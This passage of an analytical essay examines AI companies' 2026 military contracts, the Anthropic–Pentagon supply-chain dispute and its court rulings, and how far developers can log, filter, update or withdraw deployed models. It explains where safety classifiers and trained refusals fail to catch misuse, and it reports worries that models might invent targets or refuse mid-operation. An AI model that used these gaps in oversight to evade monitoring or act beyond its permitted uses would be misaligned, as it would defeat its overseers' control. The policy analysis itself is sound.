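Some negotiators tried to separate the part by where it runs instead of what it does. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, one proposal was to keep its models out of the weapons themselves and in the cloud, where they would process intelligence before an operation. Anthropic rejected it. Hvylya, a Ukrainian site summarising an article in The Atlantic, reports that the company saw the boundary between the cloud and the battlefield device as "less a wall and more of a gradient", and that OpenAI accepted a very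 similar arrangement hours later. The orchestrator's requirements support Anthropic's view, since they describe the same software moving from a connected system to one that runs alone in the field.

### "Defensive" work with Anduril

OpenAI had earlier used a different word to justify a role in a weapon system. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that on 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence technology company, to develop AI for national security missions, starting with defence against drones. A drone attack in Jordan had killed three American soldiers that January.

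According to Quartz, the aim was to help Anduril's systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". OpenAI's models would process urgent data and reduce the burden on human operators. Defense One (2024) reported that the tools would be added to Lattice, Anduril's software for connecting sensors and weapons, and help operators assess threats faster.

A spokesperson said the work was consistent with OpenAI's policies because it focused on defending against unmanned aircraft, NextGen Defense reported. Calling this work "defensive", like calling the work in the swarm contest "translation", emphasised a mild-sounding feature and drew attention away from the weapon the work would serve.

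The Anduril role was in one respect closer to the use of force than the role in the swarm contest, where OpenAI's partners excluded its technology from targeting altogether. Deciding whether an approaching object is a threat is a large part of deciding whether to shoot at it. But a counter-drone system mostly destroys machines, so its errors should kill fewer people than those of an attack swarm, unless it mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone. This difference is the best reason to treat defensive work more leniently. The reason holds only while the system stays in a defensive role, and software that recognises hostile drones over a base can do the same for an advancing army. OpenAI dropped the distinction between defensive and other work in its principles of July 2026.

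### Two tests for a component

One way to judge a part is to remove it and see whether the system still works. Without a language model, the drones in the swarm contest could still fly and an operator could still direct them through menus, but the orchestrator would lose the plain-language control that the Pentagon was trying to buy. By this test the translation software was essential, though the bidders could have used another company's model instead of OpenAI's.

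The necessity test produces odd results elsewhere. A drone can't fly without a battery, so the battery maker fails the test. Anduril had Lattice before OpenAI joined, so OpenAI passes, even though its models would help to assess targets. Necessity measures how much a system depends on a part, but it is a poor measure of how far the part's maker joined in the military purpose.

A more useful test is whether the developer adapted the part for the weapon. The Decoder reported that Anduril planned to use its database of drone threats and defence operations to train OpenAI's models. A model trained on that material is no longer a general tool, so OpenAI's work with Anduril fails the test despite its defensive aim. OpenAI's role in the swarm does better on this test because its partners were using a model that was already public, although help with installation is a small step towards adaptation.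 SpaceX and xAI, which planned to work on the whole orchestrator, would clearly fail.

The same test would have covered Google's custom engineering for Maven in 2018 but not the free TensorFlow library. Developers can apply it because they already know which data they trained on and what their engineers changed.

The test's weakness is that somebody else can adapt the model. Applied Intuition could train OpenAI's downloadable model on thousands of recorded military commands without further help from OpenAI. Better models may not need this training. A programmer could describe the vehicles and permitted formations in a page of ordinary English and give it to an unmodified model, which might then translate orders well enough to use. As general models become more capable and need less adaptation, their developers could support more weapons work while still passing the test.

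## Contract limits on use and the demand for "all lawful uses"

A developer whose general-purpose model runs on a classified network can't argue, as the supplier of one component can, that somebody else is building the weapon, because the customer can give the model almost any task. By early 2026 the Pentagon and its main AI suppliers disagreed about which operations a company could rule out, and who would decide whether a particular operation was one of them. They were no longer debating whether the armed forces could use these models in operations at all. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints an appeals court order that dates the department's first use of Claude in connection with military operations to 2024.

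An "all lawful uses" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's usage policy forbids. Statutes, the Constitution and the laws of war still apply. The clause changes who interprets the limits, because a company can interpret its own usage policy, while government lawyers interpret the law on military operations, often in secret.

### The January memo and Anthropic's two restrictions

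The department made the demand of Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, when the two were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

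On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, applied the demand to every supplier. In an AI strategy memo with a section headed, in part, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language in any contract through which the department buys AI services. After that, the officials negotiating with Anthropic could hardly accept its two restrictions without going against his written instruction.

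The department had already worked under these restrictions for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work and signed the 2025 prototype agreement. The court found no sign in the government's record that anybody there had identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

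Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the restrictions in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael between December and March. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from knowing how these models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. But Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Shoker's inference that better models could end the company's objection therefore fits autonomous weapons, but probably not surveillance.

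### The February ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not describe the models as unsafe or insecure.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would treat the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

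Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values or go beyond what the technology can do reliably, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Donald Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and a much wider ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic by the military's contractors, suppliers and partners. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

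The formal determination followed on 3 March. It rested on two statutes, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. 10 U.S.C. 3252 covers the department's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology that federal agencies buy more generally. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

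Michael kept negotiating throughout. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Outside the Pentagon, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped or suspended their use of Claude, and one of Anthropic's partners switched to another model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

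### What OpenAI's clauses limit

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of the ban and published some of the wording. On 28 February it listed three red lines that it said the contract protected: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language is narrower than these red lines.

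The contract lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the extent of this ban depends on how much human control the existing rules require.

The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the target and the setting, and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who decides which type of target a system may attack, where and for how long could be exercising enough judgement, even if the software picks the individual targets.

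A department lawyer could therefore conclude that the directive requires human judgement but not "human control", in which case OpenAI's weapons clause would add very little to it. A more generous lawyer could treat the two phrases as equivalent, and the published wording supports either reading. The agreement also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing before deployment, which already bound the department.

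The original surveillance terms had a similar weakness. They required the department to handle private information in line with a list of laws and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". If those laws permitted some form of monitoring, the contract probably did too.

On 2 March, after the public backlash, OpenAI announced stronger contract language. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which the parties understand to include deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

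The language on purchased data is probably the most valuable part of the deal. Government agencies can buy records of people's movements and habits from data brokers, so a rule permitting all lawful uses could leave a large gap in protection against surveillance. OpenAI's explicit mention of purchased data lends support to Anthropic's complaint that "lawful" was too weak a standard for surveillance.

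The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another gap. An analyst who asks a model to map a foreign network may collect records about hundreds of Americans without meaning to. Anthropic raised this concern about Claude, and OpenAI's added language does not clearly cover such unintended collection.

OpenAI also wrote that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for Directive 3000.09 in the sentence about testing, but the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. A court could take this to mean whatever policy is in force when the department uses the system. The surveillance clauses name statutes by the year Congress passed them, such as the FISA Act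 of 1978, but lawyers cite an act that way even after Congress has amended it. Unpublished parts of the agreement may settle the question.

The published text does not name anyone to settle disagreements about what the law permits. In practice the department's lawyers would decide first, because they advise the people planning the operation. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, "as with any contract". That remedy is slow, and OpenAI could use it only if it learned of the breach and was willing to confront a customer that had just blacklisted a competitor. OpenAI relied more on running the model in its own cloud with its own filters, whose strength is technical rather than contractual.

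### Google's deal and the agreements of 1 May

OpenAI wrote that it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. The other companies' contracts for classified work are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those companies accepted the terms.

Google reached its agreement in April 2026. According to press accounts, the contract states limits on use but gives Google no veto over the government's decisions. The government would therefore have the final say on whether an operation was within the limits. The limits can still matter, because officials may respect them and Google could complain if they did not. Whether the limits would survive a change in law depends on wording that neither side has released.

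Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter opposing classified work with the military, far fewer than signed the Maven letter in 2018, and the letter did not stop the deal. Google had also dropped its weapons pledge, which left the employees with less to appeal to. Classified work is harder for staff to contest because most of them cannot learn what the customer does with the model.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. In the California case, 38 people working in the AI field argued that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

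Hegseth's memo applied to all new AI contracts, so the wider set of classified-network agreements announced on 1 May probably contains the "any lawful use" language, perhaps with limits that individual companies negotiated. The table compares what is known.

| Agreement | Stated limits | Who interprets them | If law or policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defence terms, before the ban | No lethal autonomous warfare; no mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic could form its own view and refuse to make an exception | The limits stay the same |
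| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control; no intentional domestic surveillance | The department's lawyers at first; OpenAI can terminate over a breach | OpenAI says the current rules still apply, but the wording is less clear |
| Google, April 2026 | Limits reported, wording not public | The government, because Google has no veto | Not known |
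| Other agreements of 1 May 2026 | Probably whatever the law forbids | Probably the government | The limits probably move with the law |

Anthropic's terms were the only ones in the table that clearly did not depend on what the government considered lawful, and they were the ones the department would not accept.

### The government's case

Hegseth insulted Anthropic, but he also made a serious constitutional argument when he accused it of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters elect the president, who appoints a defense secretary with the Senate's consent. If a company can decide that a lawful operation is off limits, a private decision overrides a public one, and citizens who object cannot vote the company out. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department.

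The practical side of this argument is that a commander needs to know before a mission starts whether the software will do the job. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The California court regarded this as an offer to relax the rules and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role in operations. But some decisions may have to be made within minutes, so the department had reason to refuse an arrangement that depended on reaching even a helpful vendor by phone.

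The scope of the restrictions can also be unclear. A ship's defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles may be autonomous, and may kill a pilot if they misidentify an aircraft. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is "lethal autonomous warfare". If a military system used models from several vendors, each with its own list of forbidden uses and its own interpretation of that list, the system could do only what every vendor allowed.

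Judge Gregory Katsas made the strongest judicial statement of this position at the end of the Washington ruling, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). He acknowledged the danger that unconstrained models could invent targets for lethal force and that overly constrained models could shut down and cause an operation to fail. He wrote that both are national security concerns and that the Constitution leaves the balance between them to the president and the secretary.

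### The vendor's case

Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing its product's limits. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail on steep roads should say so, and it can refuse to sell them for mountain buses. Amodei made a similar claim about Claude and autonomous weapons. The comparison is weaker for surveillance, because Claude might be very good at it, and a system that does a harmful job well is not defective.

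Anthropic could also rely on its freedom not to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, so the department could have ended the arrangement without giving up any operation. A vendor in that position can withhold its own product but has no veto over the military. By September, the department had moved most of its classified work to other models.

This reply depends on the department having other suppliers. If one company's model were far better than the rest, or if every leading company refused the same uses, a refusal to sell would come much closer to a veto. The department's many agreements make that unlikely for now.

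The legal argument about surveillance is probably the hardest for the government to answer. Much of American surveillance law governs how officials obtain information about a person, and much less of it governs what they may conclude by combining millions of lawfully obtained records. Before AI, the number of analysts limited how much an agency could learn from such records. A model that can read them all removes that limit without any change in the law. Anthropic wrote that AI changes what is possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address", and lawyers could accept that point without sharing the company's politics.

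The government can answer that Congress should close such gaps, since a company's terms of service have no democratic mandate. That is right in principle, but it doesn't oblige a company to supply the surveillance tool while Congress considers the matter, and supplying it would also be a choice.

Anthropic weakened its position by offering exceptions. Commanders can plan without Claude if a use is firmly prohibited, but if Anthropic might waive the rule on request, the company has discretion over individual operations, which was what the department objected to.

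### California and the March injunction

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the two supply chain statutes have different routes for review. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It stopped the government from carrying out the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the designation under section 3252.

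Lin wrote that the injunction did not require the department to use Anthropic's products or prevent it from moving to other AI providers, as long as it followed the ordinary rules. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court had ruled on the other statute.

Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. By then the government had retreated from its main argument. A four-page memo by Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war, but nothing in the record showed how. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access or change a model after delivery, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI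 model whose workings nobody fully understands, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process, that the ban on commercial activity went beyond what the statute allowed, and that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

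Government agencies had also continued to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its software.

The judgment largely leaves open whether a military should accept a vendor's limits, because neither side disputed that the department could choose its vendor. Under Lin's ruling, the government can refuse to buy a model whose terms it dislikes, but it can't punish the vendor for criticising it or try to cut the vendor off from its other customers.

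### Washington and the September ruling

In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war.

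The judges pressed both sides at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach". Katsas was more concerned that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model a "fundamental black box".

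In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list concerned hostile and deceptive acts. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that to manipulate something means only to control or operate it skilfully, whatever the motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

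The split is partly due to the different wording of the two statutes. Section 3252, the law in the California case, refers to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. A cooperative American supplier fits that definition much less easily than the other statute's, which refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product.

The courts also disagreed about the facts. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks, and that a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Lin had examined two incidents the government relied on. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic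 executive talking to a contractor had apparently questioned Claude's use in an operation. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic had taken to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to it.

Lin's account is more detailed and makes the operational risk look small. Katsas could answer that the statute concerns risk, and that officials don't have to wait for a model to fail in combat. That is fair, but the same argument applies to every language model on the department's networks, including those that replaced Claude.

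The two rulings directly conflict on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause, so the majority concluded that the refusal prompted the designation.

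Timing can't show whether the measures responded to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. The scope of each measure is more informative. Refusing a contract term plausibly explains removing Claude from military systems, but it doesn't explain well why a defence contractor was forbidden to do unrelated business with Anthropic, or the complaints about press coverage in a risk memo. The contract dispute explains the exclusion that Katsas upheld better than it explains the wider measures that Lin struck down.

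### Whether any vendor can now set limits

Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the 2018 act at deceptive and subversive acts. She observed that turning a doorknob counts as manipulating it under the majority's definition. By her account, the majority's logic also implies that any other contractor willing and able to enforce a use restriction the department finds unreasonable now poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk.

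CCIA drew the same conclusion, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA and Anthropic both had an interest in the outcome, but their concern follows from the majority's definition, under which a law that covers saboteurs can now also apply to a software company that openly limits its product in a signed contract.

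OpenAI's case does not fit the majority's reasoning well. OpenAI runs its own filters on its cloud servers and wrote that it retains "full discretion" over them, while Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor switch it off. If the danger is that a vendor may deny a function during an operation, OpenAI has more power to do so. The department accepted OpenAI's terms anyway, presumably because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes". This suggests that the department cared more about who had authority over the limits than about the technical risk.

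In the ruling, Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model as well as on the contract, so a later court could limit the precedent to companies whose products can refuse a task. That would still include most developers of language models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The petition was still pending in November, and the exclusion under the 2018 act remained in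 force.

### Limits written by Congress

Legislation would answer the government's objection to private vetoes, because elected representatives would set the limits. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued for including such rules in the annual defence bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The bill for fiscal year 2027 had not become law at the start of December.

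If Congress banned a form of surveillance, every contract with an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude it from that day, even if the company had never asked for a limit. If Congress later repealed the ban, or if the department relaxed a limit that existed only in its own directive, the contracts would become less restrictive without renegotiation.

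## What a developer can see and stop after transfer

A limit on military use works in practice only if the developer can detect violations and act on them. After delivery, a developer may still be able to log what users ask, block some requests, update the model or its filters, and withdraw the service. How many of these powers it keeps depends mostly on where the model runs.

The table compares four routes by which a model reaches a military customer, ordered from most developer control to least. Contracts can change the details, and the routes can overlap. For example, the Maven Smart System is an integrator's product that works with classified data.

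| Where the model runs | Log requests | Block requests | Update | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cloud | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Yes, with filters or by closing accounts | At any time | At once |
| A government classified network | Only if the customer gives cleared staff access | Only through filters that the customer lets the developer run | By supplying a new model, which the customer must approve | No, if the customer holds the copy |
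| An integrator's product | Only what the integrator shares | The integrator can, but the developer usually cannot | By supplying a new version to the integrator | By ending the integrator's contract, though installed copies may keep working |
| Anywhere, from open weights | No | No | By publishing a new version, which nobody has to adopt | No |

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Every copy of a model includes this training because it is part of the model's parameters. A filter is separate software that checks requests or answers, so whoever runs it can loosen it or switch it off.

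### The developer's own cloud

Customers who send requests to the developer's servers never hold a copy of the model, so the developer can end their use by closing the account. In its statement of 26 February 2026, Anthropic said that it had cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies, and that this had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Outsiders can't check that figure. Any cloud provider could cut off customers in the same way, as long as it knew who they were.

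OpenAI claims to have kept this kind of control even though its Pentagon agreement covers classified networks. Its February post describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack" that the company runs itself. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of forbidden use. OpenAI wrote that running and updating them would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. It also promised not to supply models without safety training or install models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone).

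The claim of independent verification goes further than the published terms. The contract language in the post doesn't give OpenAI a right to read the department's requests, and the government blacked out the amendment's section on system oversight. A classifier could block a request without anyone at OpenAI reading it, but the company would know little about what the classifier had blocked or missed.

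Even a classifier with access to every word would struggle to enforce some of OpenAI's limits. An analyst's request for a list of everyone who visited two particular addresses in the same week would look the same whether the visitors were foreign agents or American protesters, and whether or not the analyst had legal authority to ask. OpenAI's contract bars *intentional* surveillance of Americans, but users rarely state their intentions in a prompt. Classifiers should work better when the text itself contains the forbidden content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

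Cleared staff could supply some of the missing context. But OpenAI says the researchers it promised to keep "in the loop" will help improve the systems over time, which sounds closer to product development than to reviewing individual requests. An engineer who saw a violation couldn't discuss the classified details with colleagues who lacked clearance, so a handful of people would have to decide whether to confront the customer.

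OpenAI's most concrete technical argument is that powering autonomous weapons would require a model on the device itself, which the contract does not cover. That is a real obstacle for a drone that must keep fighting after jamming cuts its radio link, but much less of one for ranking targets before takeoff, because a model in the cloud can do that.

### Claude on classified networks

Anthropic kept much less control over Claude Gov, the models it built for national security customers. The department had used them since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit, gives the most detailed public account of what a developer can do in that position.

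The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. The safeguards are much weaker on Claude Gov. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the program cannot block a request or change how the model behaves. The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit".

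Anthropic also has little power to change a Claude model after deployment. The model is static, and the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. To change its behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement. The department and its cloud providers then test the new model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with earlier baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

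Much of this rests on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in showing that the company could not sabotage its own product. But the government never rebutted his account and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument, so the findings are unusually solid for evidence from one side.

The same facts weakened Anthropic's claim that its two restrictions protected people. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had told the Washington appeals court it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch". It therefore could not have disabled Claude in the middle of a war, as the department had warned it might, but it also could not have noticed an agency using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Apart from what the model would refuse, the restrictions worked only as long as the department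 and its contractors chose to honour them.

A developer that cannot see prompts may still learn from people how its model is used. The court record contains one example, in which an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael then complained in his risk memo that the company's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems", and listed this among the reasons the risk had grown. Asking contractors was one of the few means of oversight Anthropic had left. Other suppliers now have reason to think that a similar question could lose them business.

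### Who decides how often a model refuses

Military customers have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which the commercial version may refuse to work with. An analyst studying a foreign chemical weapons programme also has to ask questions that would look alarming from a member of the public. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who said the department could not work with a model that unexpectedly blocked certain applications. But trained refusals are the only technical limit that still works where the developer has no access, so it matters who sets them.

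The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Google agreed to help the government adjust its safety filters on request, relaying a report by The Information that cited one unnamed person. "Adjust" could cover anything from fixing a filter that blocks medical terms to removing one that blocks targeting questions, and without the contract, outsiders can't tell which requests Google would have to accept. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said the agreement's wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons describes what the parties intend but doesn't make other uses a breach. If the report and Bullock are both right, Google has weaker technical control than OpenAI claims to have, and little contractual control to make up for it.

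OpenAI's case is more confusing. The P00003 text that The Intercept received defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not explain which kinds of request the models should stop refusing. The consumer version of ChatGPT told The Intercept that it could not help prioritise drone strikes on particular fighters.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the text appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the final agreement did not contain it. He said the company had "never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase was in force, but its path to that answer was less tidy:

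- The Intercept's request under the Freedom of Information Act had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the released papers carried a draft marking.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.
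- Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without a date.

A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, told The Intercept that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. Another spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would still be true if the parties had signed a contract containing the phrase and later replaced it, whereas Evans's denial would be false.

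OpenAI's version is plausible, since lawyers often exchange drafts before signing and government offices often release the wrong file. But the lawyer's first answer is hard to dismiss, and the signed version of 27 February cannot settle the question because the government blacked out the corresponding passage. OpenAI itself says the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse, so that part is not in dispute.

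Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, because separate filters could still block some requests even if the model answered nearly everything. But minimal refusal would shift the job of blocking requests from the model to filters that someone other than OpenAI may sometimes run.

### Claude inside Maven

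The department used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). If anybody outside the government could tell which model had handled a particular request, it would be Palantir rather than Anthropic.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the joint American and Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Maven, and 13,000 within a month.

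Some of the evidence that Claude was used in the war is on the record. Two days before it began, Anthropic wrote that the department used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said starting to move away from Anthropic's products would take more than a month. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) described those products as "currently being used in US military operations in Iran".

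Accounts of what Claude did in the Iran war rest on unnamed sources. The Washington Post's sources, as McNamee summarised them, called Claude a key part of the campaign because it was embedded in Maven, which was producing targets and ranking them in real time. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that CBS News's sources also said the military had used Claude in the war. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which ran the bombardment, had used the model for tasks including "target identification". A named official and three newsrooms all indicate that the military used Claude, so its use is close to certain, though the newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. "Target identification" could mean proposing a building to bomb or summarising reports about a building that an analyst had already chosen.

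Scientific American described Claude's role as summarising information and pointed out that it "can't pull a trigger". If people approved the strikes, this use was probably within Anthropic's terms, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare but not help with targeting. So the reporting does not establish that anyone broke the policy, though it does establish that Anthropic had no way of checking.

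Amodei has come close to saying so. On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked him whether the military had used his company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know, according to Biddle. The court's findings make this convenient answer believable, but they also mean he could not have ruled out that the tools were used.

A developer would have even more trouble checking whether people exercise real judgement over a model's output, because the evidence is in how staff behave. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day had once taken 50 people two weeks, and that one person could now do it in four hours. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that he offered this as evidence that targeting is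 a process and that AI does not pick the targets. But four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds per strike, though other people may check the plan afterwards. Anthropic or OpenAI could read every prompt from such a session and still not know whether anyone had checked the answers properly.

### Removing Claude from military systems

In 2026 the department tried to remove Claude from its own systems, and the work took more than six months even though the department has far more authority over those systems than any developer. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the change, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in that period. Withdrawing Claude would have been dangerous for Anthropic even if it had had the technical means.

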